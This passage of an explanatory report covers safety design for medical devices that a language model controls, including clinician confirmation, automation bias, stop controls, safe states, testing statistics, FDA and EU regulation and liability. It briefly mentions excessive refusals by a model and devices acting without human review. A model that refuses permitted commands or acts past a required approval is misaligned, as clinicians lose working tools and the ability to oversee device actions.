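Experience helped, but even the very experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, because the AI product was simulated.

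Training in using AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

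Approving an AI-written draft is somewhat like approving a function call. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

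Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. But in one simulation cited in the same review, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, and nobody will spend that long checking a table movement. The review also points out that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

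A clinician confirming their own command has an easier job than these physicians did. If they said "fifteen" and are asked to confirm "fifty", they only have to notice the difference, not work out the right answer. The mammogram results are therefore probably too pessimistic for simple commands. They are more relevant when the model has made part of the decision itself, such as how far "a little" is or which blood vessels a surgeon needs to see.

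#### Evidence from spoken read-back

Air traffic control is a closer comparison. A controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. In *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996) studied 48 hours of recordings from eight US facilities. About 1% of the read-backs contained an error, and in 40% of those cases the controller missed the error or did not correct it. In a smaller study, *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) found nine errors in 1,169 instructions, and two of the errors went uncorrected.

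These were trained professionals who knew that listening for such errors was part of their job. Cardosi and colleagues warn that catching the errors is difficult, particularly alongside other duties, which a physician steering a needle also has. They also found that errors were more common when instructions contained more pieces of information. A read-back for a device should therefore cover one change at a time.

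Read-back has also caught errors in hospitals. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) describes laboratory staff at three healthcare organisations who asked the people they telephoned to repeat critical test results. The staff found 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). Each request and repetition took 12.8 seconds on average, or about six minutes for every error found. The count doesn't include errors that both people missed.

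People often leave out the read-back when they are under pressure. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* reports that trauma teams used closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms what they heard, for 111 of 151 medication orders and 13 of 21 blood orders. The researchers began the study after an incomplete spoken order led to a young woman receiving the wrong type of blood. Software can produce a read-back every time, but it can't make anyone listen to it.

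#### Evidence from overridden alerts

Infusion pumps request confirmation very often, and nurses override most of the alerts. In the 13.7 million infusions that Souza and colleagues analysed, the pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions that used the drug library. Nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts that allowed it, including 92.9% of the soft-limit warnings and 97.8% of the warnings about a large change in rate. About 136,000 alerts, out of 3.8 million, led someone to change the setting. Souza and colleagues note that a high override rate often means the alerts concern expected changes, such as a nurse gradually raising a dose.

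Overriding a warning can be appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of warnings shown to clinicians when they prescribe drugs. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings, and experts who checked the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% to be appropriate. The lowest figure was 63.4% for allergy warnings, but zero for warnings about two drugs interacting. Clinicians most often said that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Five of the studies looked at harm, and Poly and colleagues list an increase in adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides in all five.

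The override rate alone can't show whether a confirmation step works. Someone also has to examine the function calls that people approved. A developer testing a voice system could insert wrong calls at random in a simulator and count how many the clinicians reject.

Limits that nobody can override stop some of the errors that people let through. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusions in newborns and infants. Staff overrode 79% of the soft maximum alerts. The hard maximum, which they could not override, stopped 160 attempts to exceed it, some at 7 to 29 times the limit. But the soft alerts led staff to reprogram or cancel 2,093 infusions, so removing them would have lost far more corrections than the hard maximum made. Most of the alerts came from 17% of infusions, so a nurse caring for one of those patients would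 have seen many more than average.

### How much to confirm

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, sort medical language models by what they are allowed to do:

- **L0:** The model gives general information, such as what an MRI scan is.
- **L1:** It extracts or summarises information, such as the medications in a discharge note.
- **L2:** It makes a recommendation for a particular patient but takes no action.
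- **L3:** It plans and uses software tools to prepare actions, which a clinician has to review before anything happens.

Their examples of L3 are mostly draft orders, referrals and messages, but the definition also fits a device. The MRI system would be at L3 with its confirmation step turned on. The step was off in the tests, so the system acted without review, which is beyond what the scale covers.

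Ye and colleagues treat review as a weak point of L3. They cite research in which clinicians ignored some automated suggestions and accepted others too readily, and they argue that busy workflows and long sessions make it hard to review every step critically. They suggest letting future systems carry out low-risk steps without separate approval if someone has approved those steps in advance and explicit policies and access controls apply.

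They also prefer a system that acts on few tasks and is nearly always right to one that acts on most tasks and is often wrong. For example, they compare 99% accuracy on 20% of tasks with 80% accuracy on 80% of tasks. In 1,000 tasks, the first system would make 2 mistakes and hand 800 tasks back to people, while the second would make 160 mistakes and hand back 200. The first is clearly better for moving a patient, but it would be of little use to a surgeon who wants the next CT image, because it hands back four requests in five.

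The best argument for requiring clinicians to confirm every action is that developers can't always predict which actions are harmless. For example, moving the imaged slice doesn't touch the patient, but it can mislead a physician who is guiding a needle. It is also easy to remember a single rule that nothing happens without approval.

But confirming every command takes time and attention. The laboratory read-backs took 12.8 seconds each, and at that rate 30 confirmations would add 6.4 minutes to a procedure. If only three of the commands were risky, confirming just those would take 38 seconds. The pump data also suggest that a clinician who approves 27 harmless calls may approve the three risky ones just as automatically. This is an inference from alerts, which differ from read-backs of a clinician's own commands, but it is a good reason not to add confirmations that serve no purpose.

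Confirming only the riskier calls is the better default, with some conditions. The software should decide whether to ask for approval based on the call the model generates, not the physician's command. If the physician asks to move the slices and the model generates `moveTable`, the software will ask for approval because the call moves the patient. Which calls need approval should also depend on the situation. A slice movement might need no approval while the physician is planning the procedure but need it once the needle is in. Since the scanner can't detect the needle, someone would have to tell the software, perhaps by pressing a button when the needle goes in. The software should block calls that would never be acceptable instead of asking for approval, because someone could approve them.

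Overriding a warning should take a different action from confirming an ordinary function call. If the same button does both, a clinician can dismiss the warning out of habit. Following Alt's suggestion about overrides, the software could require the clinician to select the hazard, such as "needle in place", before the override button works.

### Who has control of the device

In an operating room, the surgeon may be speaking to a device while a nurse uses its panel and an assistant has a foot on its pedal. Requiring confirmation doesn't determine whose commands the device should follow.

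A pedal or a sterile panel lets surgeons change a setting without asking a nurse, but there isn't room for a separate control for every function. Wickel, Yilmaz and colleagues studied this problem for SDC networks in *Dynamic control assignment and automated risk assessment for external control interfaces*. SDC makes it technically possible for one pedal to operate the drill at one stage of an operation and another device at the next.

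Changing what a pedal does creates new risks. For example, a control that is too coarse for the task must never operate a critical function. Wickel and colleagues therefore outline a way to describe controls and the functions they might operate, so that software can propose suitable pairings and prohibit unsafe ones. They found that SDC's existing descriptions needed additions for this. *Integrating machine-readable user interface requirements into open networked operating rooms* (Yilmaz, Stegemann and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, covers user interface requirements that software can read.

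A developer could treat the voice system as one more control with its own description. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which voice worked better for starting separate actions and gestures for continuous adjustment. A pairing rule might therefore allow voice to start a sequence but not to steer a table continuously, which would still require a pedal or joystick.

The software also needs rules for handing over control. Only one person or panel should control a given function at a time, and every panel should show which one has control. If a nurse takes over the table from its own panel, the voice system should lose control of the table immediately, and the gate should delete any call still waiting for approval, because that call was based on the table's old position.

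Staff must be able to take control even if the voice system fails to release it. In the MRI tests, one of the five spoken commands to release the scanner failed. A technologist should be able to take control from the console even if the laptop has crashed. According to ISO/IEEE (2024), SDC's base standard allocates responsibilities among connected devices so that manufacturers know what to expect from each other's products, but the hospital still has to decide which person in the room has priority.

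### Stopping without the voice system

A physician using the MRI system can interrupt the model's actions and answers at any time by speaking. The interruption has to pass through the whole speech system, and only three of five "stop" commands succeeded while the scanner was running. The system's 14 functions include one that stops a sequence but none specifically for stopping the table. The arm controller handles STOP words with a rule that bypasses its language model, but the rule still needs a correct transcript.

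Speech can't be the only way to stop a device. A device that moves also needs a button or pedal that acts directly on its controller and works even when the room is loud, the network is down or the language model is still generating text. Stopping a movement should never require confirmation.

If a pedal sends one message over a network to start a movement and another to stop it, a lost connection could leave the device running. *Mechanism for Safe Remote Activation of Networked Surgical and PoC Devices* (Kasparick et al., 2016) proposes that the control must keep renewing the activation. The device runs only while the renewals arrive, so it stops if someone releases the pedal, the cable comes loose or the software crashes.

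The distance a device travels after losing the signal depends on how long it waits for the next renewal:

extra distance = speed × waiting time + braking distance

In an invented example, a table moving at 20 millimetres per second starts to brake if no renewal arrives for 0.3 seconds, during which it would travel 6 millimetres. If the physician relied on a spoken command that took 5 seconds to act, the table would travel 100 millimetres before braking. A shorter waiting time would reduce the 6 millimetres further, but a brief network delay could then stop the table unintentionally.

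After someone releases the stop button, the software should require a new command before restarting the movement, because the patient or staff may have moved in the meantime.

### A different safe state for each device

The renewal method assumes that stopping is safe. This is usually true of a table or a drill, but a ventilator that stopped whenever it lost its network connection could kill the patient. The developer has to define a safe state for each device, which is the condition it goes to or stays in when a command fails or control is lost. A clinical team would have to check these examples for the particular device and procedure:

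| Device | Possible safe state | What could go wrong with simply cutting the power |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive arm | Holds its position | The arm could drop onto the person |
| Robot with a bone saw | The blade stops and the arm holds still | The arm could sag while the blade is in the bone |
| Ultrasound robot | Reduces its pressure on the skin | The probe could stay pressed against the patient |
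| MRI scanner during a needle procedure | The table stays still and imaging continues | The physician could lose sight of the needle |
| Infusion pump | Depends on the drug | Blood pressure could fall if the drug was supporting it |
| Ventilator | Continues to ventilate and sounds an alarm | A patient who can't breathe unaided would receive no air |

Freezing is not always safe, even for a robot, because an arm that holds its position may be trapping someone's hand. People nearby also need a way to move the arm by hand or back it away slowly. The arm controller's REST command, which moves every joint, does not provide this.

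If the voice system fails, a ventilator should keep ventilating the patient at its current settings, reject further remote calls and leave its own panel working. The action set should not include a function that turns ventilation off, so that a misheard "stop" can't do so.

Keeping the current settings after a stop command is safe only if those settings are right. Suppose a clinician approves 21 percent oxygen by mistake, notices, and says "stop". Keeping that setting would preserve the error. Automatically restoring the previous one might also be wrong, because the patient's condition or another setting may have changed since. The ventilator could show the previous value and let the clinician restore it with one press on its panel, without going through the language model.

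An emergency button that shut down every connected device in the room would be dangerous. One button could stop the movement of both the table and the robot, but it should leave the ventilator, pumps and lights running.

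## Showing that the restrictions are adequate: risk analysis, testing and regulation

A manufacturer that wants to sell a device controlled through a language model has to argue that the remaining risk to patients is acceptable. It lists the ways the system could hurt someone, names the restriction that addresses each one, and supplies evidence that the restriction works. Three international standards shape much of this argument.

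### Which restrictions count for most

ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It gives manufacturers three ways to reduce a risk, in order of preference:

1. Design the hazard out.
2. Add a protective measure.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

The standard has no special category for language models, so placing their restrictions on this scale takes some judgement:

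| Restriction | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a function out of the action set | Safe design | The model has no way to cause the operation |
| A gateway that cannot write to devices | Safe design | A wrong proposal has no effect |
| Range, state and priority checks | Protective measure | The model can still generate a dangerous call, but code rejects it |
| A stop pedal wired to the device's controller | Protective measure | It ends a movement that has already started |
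| Confirmation enforced by code | Protective measure that relies on a person | Code holds the call, but the clinician has to notice the mistake |
| A warning that the clinician can dismiss | Safety information | The call goes ahead if the clinician ignores it |

The model's own refusals are a poor basis for arguing that the restrictions are adequate. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that each risk control measure works, and refusals vary too much to be verified. A manufacturer can keep refusals as an extra protection without relying on them.

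The standard also asks whether a measure creates new risks, as freezing a robot arm can.

### What the software standards require

IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. As amended in 2015, it sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk, class B could contribute to a non-serious injury, and class C to a serious injury or death. Class B requires a documented architecture and checks on individual units of code. Class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

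When choosing the software's safety class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, so a low error rate in tests cannot move a ventilator controller out of class C. A safeguard outside the software, such as a ventilator that rejects dangerous settings by itself, might justify a lower class.

A commercial language model would probably count as "software of unknown provenance", the standard's term for software not developed specifically for the device. The manufacturer has to specify what it needs from such software and evaluate any list of known faults the supplier publishes. No list could cover every wrong call a language model might generate, so it is much easier to keep the model separate from the code that checks its calls and base the safety argument on that code.

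IEC 60601-1-10 applies to devices that measure something about the patient and use the result to adjust treatment automatically. It doesn't cover the command "Set the inspired oxygen to 45 percent", because the clinician chooses the setting, but it does cover "Keep the blood oxygen above 92 percent", which requires the system to read a sensor and keep adjusting the oxygen.

For a closed-loop device, the manufacturer has to describe how patients are likely to respond, limit the controller's output, and test it against disturbances such as a loose sensor. The device also needs a fallback mode for when automatic control fails. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses similar topics in its 2023 guidance on these devices. A cautious design would let the language model set only the target and leave continuous adjustment to conventional software.

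### Finding the hazards: a robot for mammography

Some women cannot hold the positions that a breast X-ray requires, and staff cannot support them during the exposure because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses the risks of MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that hold the patient in place. MammoBot accepts spoken commands such as "stop", though the paper does not describe a language model.

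The team first divided the procedure into eight steps, with help from radiographers, engineers and a spinal injury charity. It then used SHARD to consider what would happen at each step if the action were missing, unwanted, too early, too late or wrong in value. It also used STPA, a method for finding unsafe interactions between parts that are all working correctly, to examine mistakes by radiographers and patients.

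Many of the hazards came from timing and misunderstanding rather than broken parts. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture while the patient was still moving, or the patient might move away before the arms had returned to rest.

The analysis changed an early requirement that the robot respond to the radiographer within one second. In the revised design, software must first confirm that the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit starts after those checks. The revised design also requires the robot to wait for the patient to settle after a change of posture and to repeat its checks after an interruption.

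The same five questions would be useful for the MRI system's table function. These answers are invented examples:

| Question | Possible hazard | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing? | The physician says "stop" and the table keeps moving | A physical stop control |
| Unwanted? | A remark to a nurse moves the table | Confirmation of the specific call |
| Too early? | The table moves before the needle is out | A check on a "needle in place" switch |
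| Too late? | An approved movement starts after someone has repositioned the patient | An expiry time and a repeated state check |
| Wrong value? | The table moves 500 millimetres instead of 50 | A limit on each movement |

A manufacturer can use this kind of analysis to decide what to test, but not to predict how often each failure will happen. Stefanakos and colleagues rated hazards as high, medium, low or merely annoying, without estimating probabilities. They warned that the analysis is much less useful if the finished system differs from the design.

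### How many tests are enough

The MRI system completed several tasks in all 25 typed attempts. That sounds reliable, but 25 successes are compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 attempts, p is 0.113. A system that failed 11.3% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 25.

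To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000 trials without a failure

One failure raises the required number of trials to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a dangerous function, because at 30 commands per procedure it would mean about one failure every 333 procedures.

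A simulator could run 30,000 commands in under four days, at the MRI system's response time of 10.5 seconds each. Collecting that many from real use would take 1,000 procedures at 30 commands each. But the simulated commands have to resemble what clinicians will say. Repeating 11 sentences thousands of times would give a precise failure rate for those sentences and little information about any others.

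The FDA faces the same problem. According to an agency paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

Ordinary code is much easier to test than a language model. A rule that compares a ventilator's current oxygen setting with the requested one takes two whole numbers, each with 80 possible values, so it has 6,400 possible inputs. A developer can test all of them, and the results will still hold if the language model changes.

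### Why error rates do not simply multiply

Suppose a model generates a wrong call for 1 command in 100, a software check misses 10% of wrong calls, and a clinician also misses 10%. Multiplying the three rates gives 1 undetected error in 10,000 commands. That is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, but they often fail on the same calls.

In this invented example, 10,000 commands lead to 100 wrong calls. Most are obviously wrong, but ten contain a plausible value:

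| Type of wrong call | Number | Missed by the check | Missed by the clinician | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Plausible | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Each safeguard still misses 10% of the wrong calls, but six errors instead of one get past both. A wrong value that passes the software check is also likely to look reasonable to a tired clinician.

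The correct calculation uses the rate at which each safeguard fails on the errors that reach it:

P(harmful call) = P(wrong call) × P(check misses it) × P(clinician misses it, given that the check did)

Here the product is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 in 10,000. To measure the last factor, the manufacturer has to insert wrong calls while all the safeguards are running. Testing the clinician separately could also miss a change in behaviour, because people may check less carefully when they know software has already checked.

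Safeguards can also fail together because they share a component, as a spoken command and a spoken approval share a speech recogniser.

### What US regulators have authorised

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device in which a language model triggers device operations. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, the category that includes language models.

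One company's account conflicts with this. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had received clearance for what it called the first medical software to use language models that talk to patients. The software helps people with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists it as a drug dose calculator, cleared on December 23, 2025.

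The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *UpDoc*, describes a conversation service and a separate clinical service, which calculates the insulin instructions from limits and rules set by a healthcare provider. The summary does not mention a language model. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, concludes from this summary and a patent that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the dose.

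UpDoc is a useful precedent for keeping a language model out of the dose calculation, but not for letting one control a device, because it gives instructions to patients and does not operate an insulin pump.

#### Rules still under discussion

The FDA has no final guidance specific to generative AI in medical devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The agency has since listed a final version among the guidance it plans to publish.

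In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for comments by October 19. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not draft or final guidance and proposes no change in policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

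According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper rates a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A model that moves an MRI table after a physician approves would rank below one that moves it on its own, but both would rank above one that only provides information with the same potential for harm.

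The paper proposes testing the complete device, not just the language model inside it. The tests would check whether the device stays within its intended scope, and would also count excessive refusals as failures. For systems that use tools, the tests would check whether the model recognises tool errors and stops for human approval before an irreversible action. The next stage could include "shadow deployment", in which software records the device's outputs during real care without showing them to clinicians.

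The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to the companies that would benefit, strongly supports this because studies before approval are expensive and test only one version of a product. Monitoring can reveal unusual failures that no trial would find, but a table that moves the wrong way may injure a patient before anyone notices a pattern. The exchange makes more sense for a function that changes a display than for one that moves a table.

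### A precedent for voice control

The FDA has already cleared devices that clinicians control by voice. One is Stryker's Connected OR Hub (K212055), cleared on December 16, 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. Innolitics has published the clearance letter and Stryker's summary.

Surgeons speak through a headset to adjust compatible cameras, lights, monitors, pumps and insufflators. Voice control is optional, and if it fails, staff can still change settings with a touchscreen, a remote control or buttons on the camera.

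Stryker used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It compared the hub with three earlier versions. The evidence came from laboratory tests, including electrical safety, usability and software validation under IEC 62304, and included no clinical data.

This shows that voice control of surgical equipment can reach the market without a clinical trial. But a manufacturer might not be able to replace the hub's speech software with a language model on the same evidence. Under the 510(k) rules, new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A language model probably would, because it can turn an unclear sentence into a valid call for the wrong function.

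### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter requirements for riskier systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. A confirmation button alone would therefore be weak evidence of compliance, especially if clinicians approved nearly everything.

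The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the starting date for AI in regulated products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2, 2028 at the latest. But EU medical-device law already applies, and it requires the same order of preference as ISO 14971.

### When the model changes after approval

A language model may change several times during the life of an MRI scanner, and the original test results do not cover the new versions.

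In the US, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. According to the FDA's letter to UpDoc, changes consistent with the plan do not need a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans for AI devices.

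UpDoc's plan permits six kinds of change, including new languages, new insulin products and a different maximum configurable dose, but not replacing a language model. Every change must pass all the automated tests and keep the dosing rules deterministic.

When a manufacturer rents a model over the internet, the provider may change or withdraw it. The FDA's discussion paper raises this problem, and Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. A new version should also be blocked from controlling the device until it passes the full set of tests, including those for stop commands and out-of-scope commands. Storing the model on the hospital's own computers avoids unexpected changes, but someone still has to decide when to replace it.

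### Who is liable for a confirmed mistake

Suppose a physician tells a pump to run at "fifteen", the system reads back "fifty", the physician confirms it, and the overdose harms the patient. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, describe three parties who might be liable, though few court decisions deal with AI in surgery.

The physician could be negligent if a reasonably careful colleague would have noticed the error. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software, reasoning that they should have verified critical information themselves. A clear read-back of "fifty" would make the physician's position worse.

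The developer could be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a missing warning. The case against the developer would be stronger if the system's confirmation prompt had said only "Continue?", or if the developer knew that the system often confused those two numbers and had not told users. The hospital could be liable if it did not vet the system, failed to install an update, or kept using the system despite repeated errors. Contracts can shift some of the cost from the developer to the hospital.

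FDA clearance does not settle questions of liability. In its letter to Stryker, the agency states that it does not evaluate contract liability warranties. In the EU, a new product liability directive that explicitly covers software applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. They argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products. This is reasonable for design faults, since a physician cannot inspect the model or test thousands of commands. It is less convincing when the system displays the wrong number clearly and the physician approves it anyway.

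Clinicians reliably miss some errors, and manufacturers know this when they design the confirmation step. A manufacturer that relies mainly on this step to protect against a foreseeable mistake shifts much of the legal risk to the clinician without removing the danger to the patient. To work out what went wrong, investigators would need a record of the audio, the transcript, the function call, the exact read-back, the approval and the pump's response.
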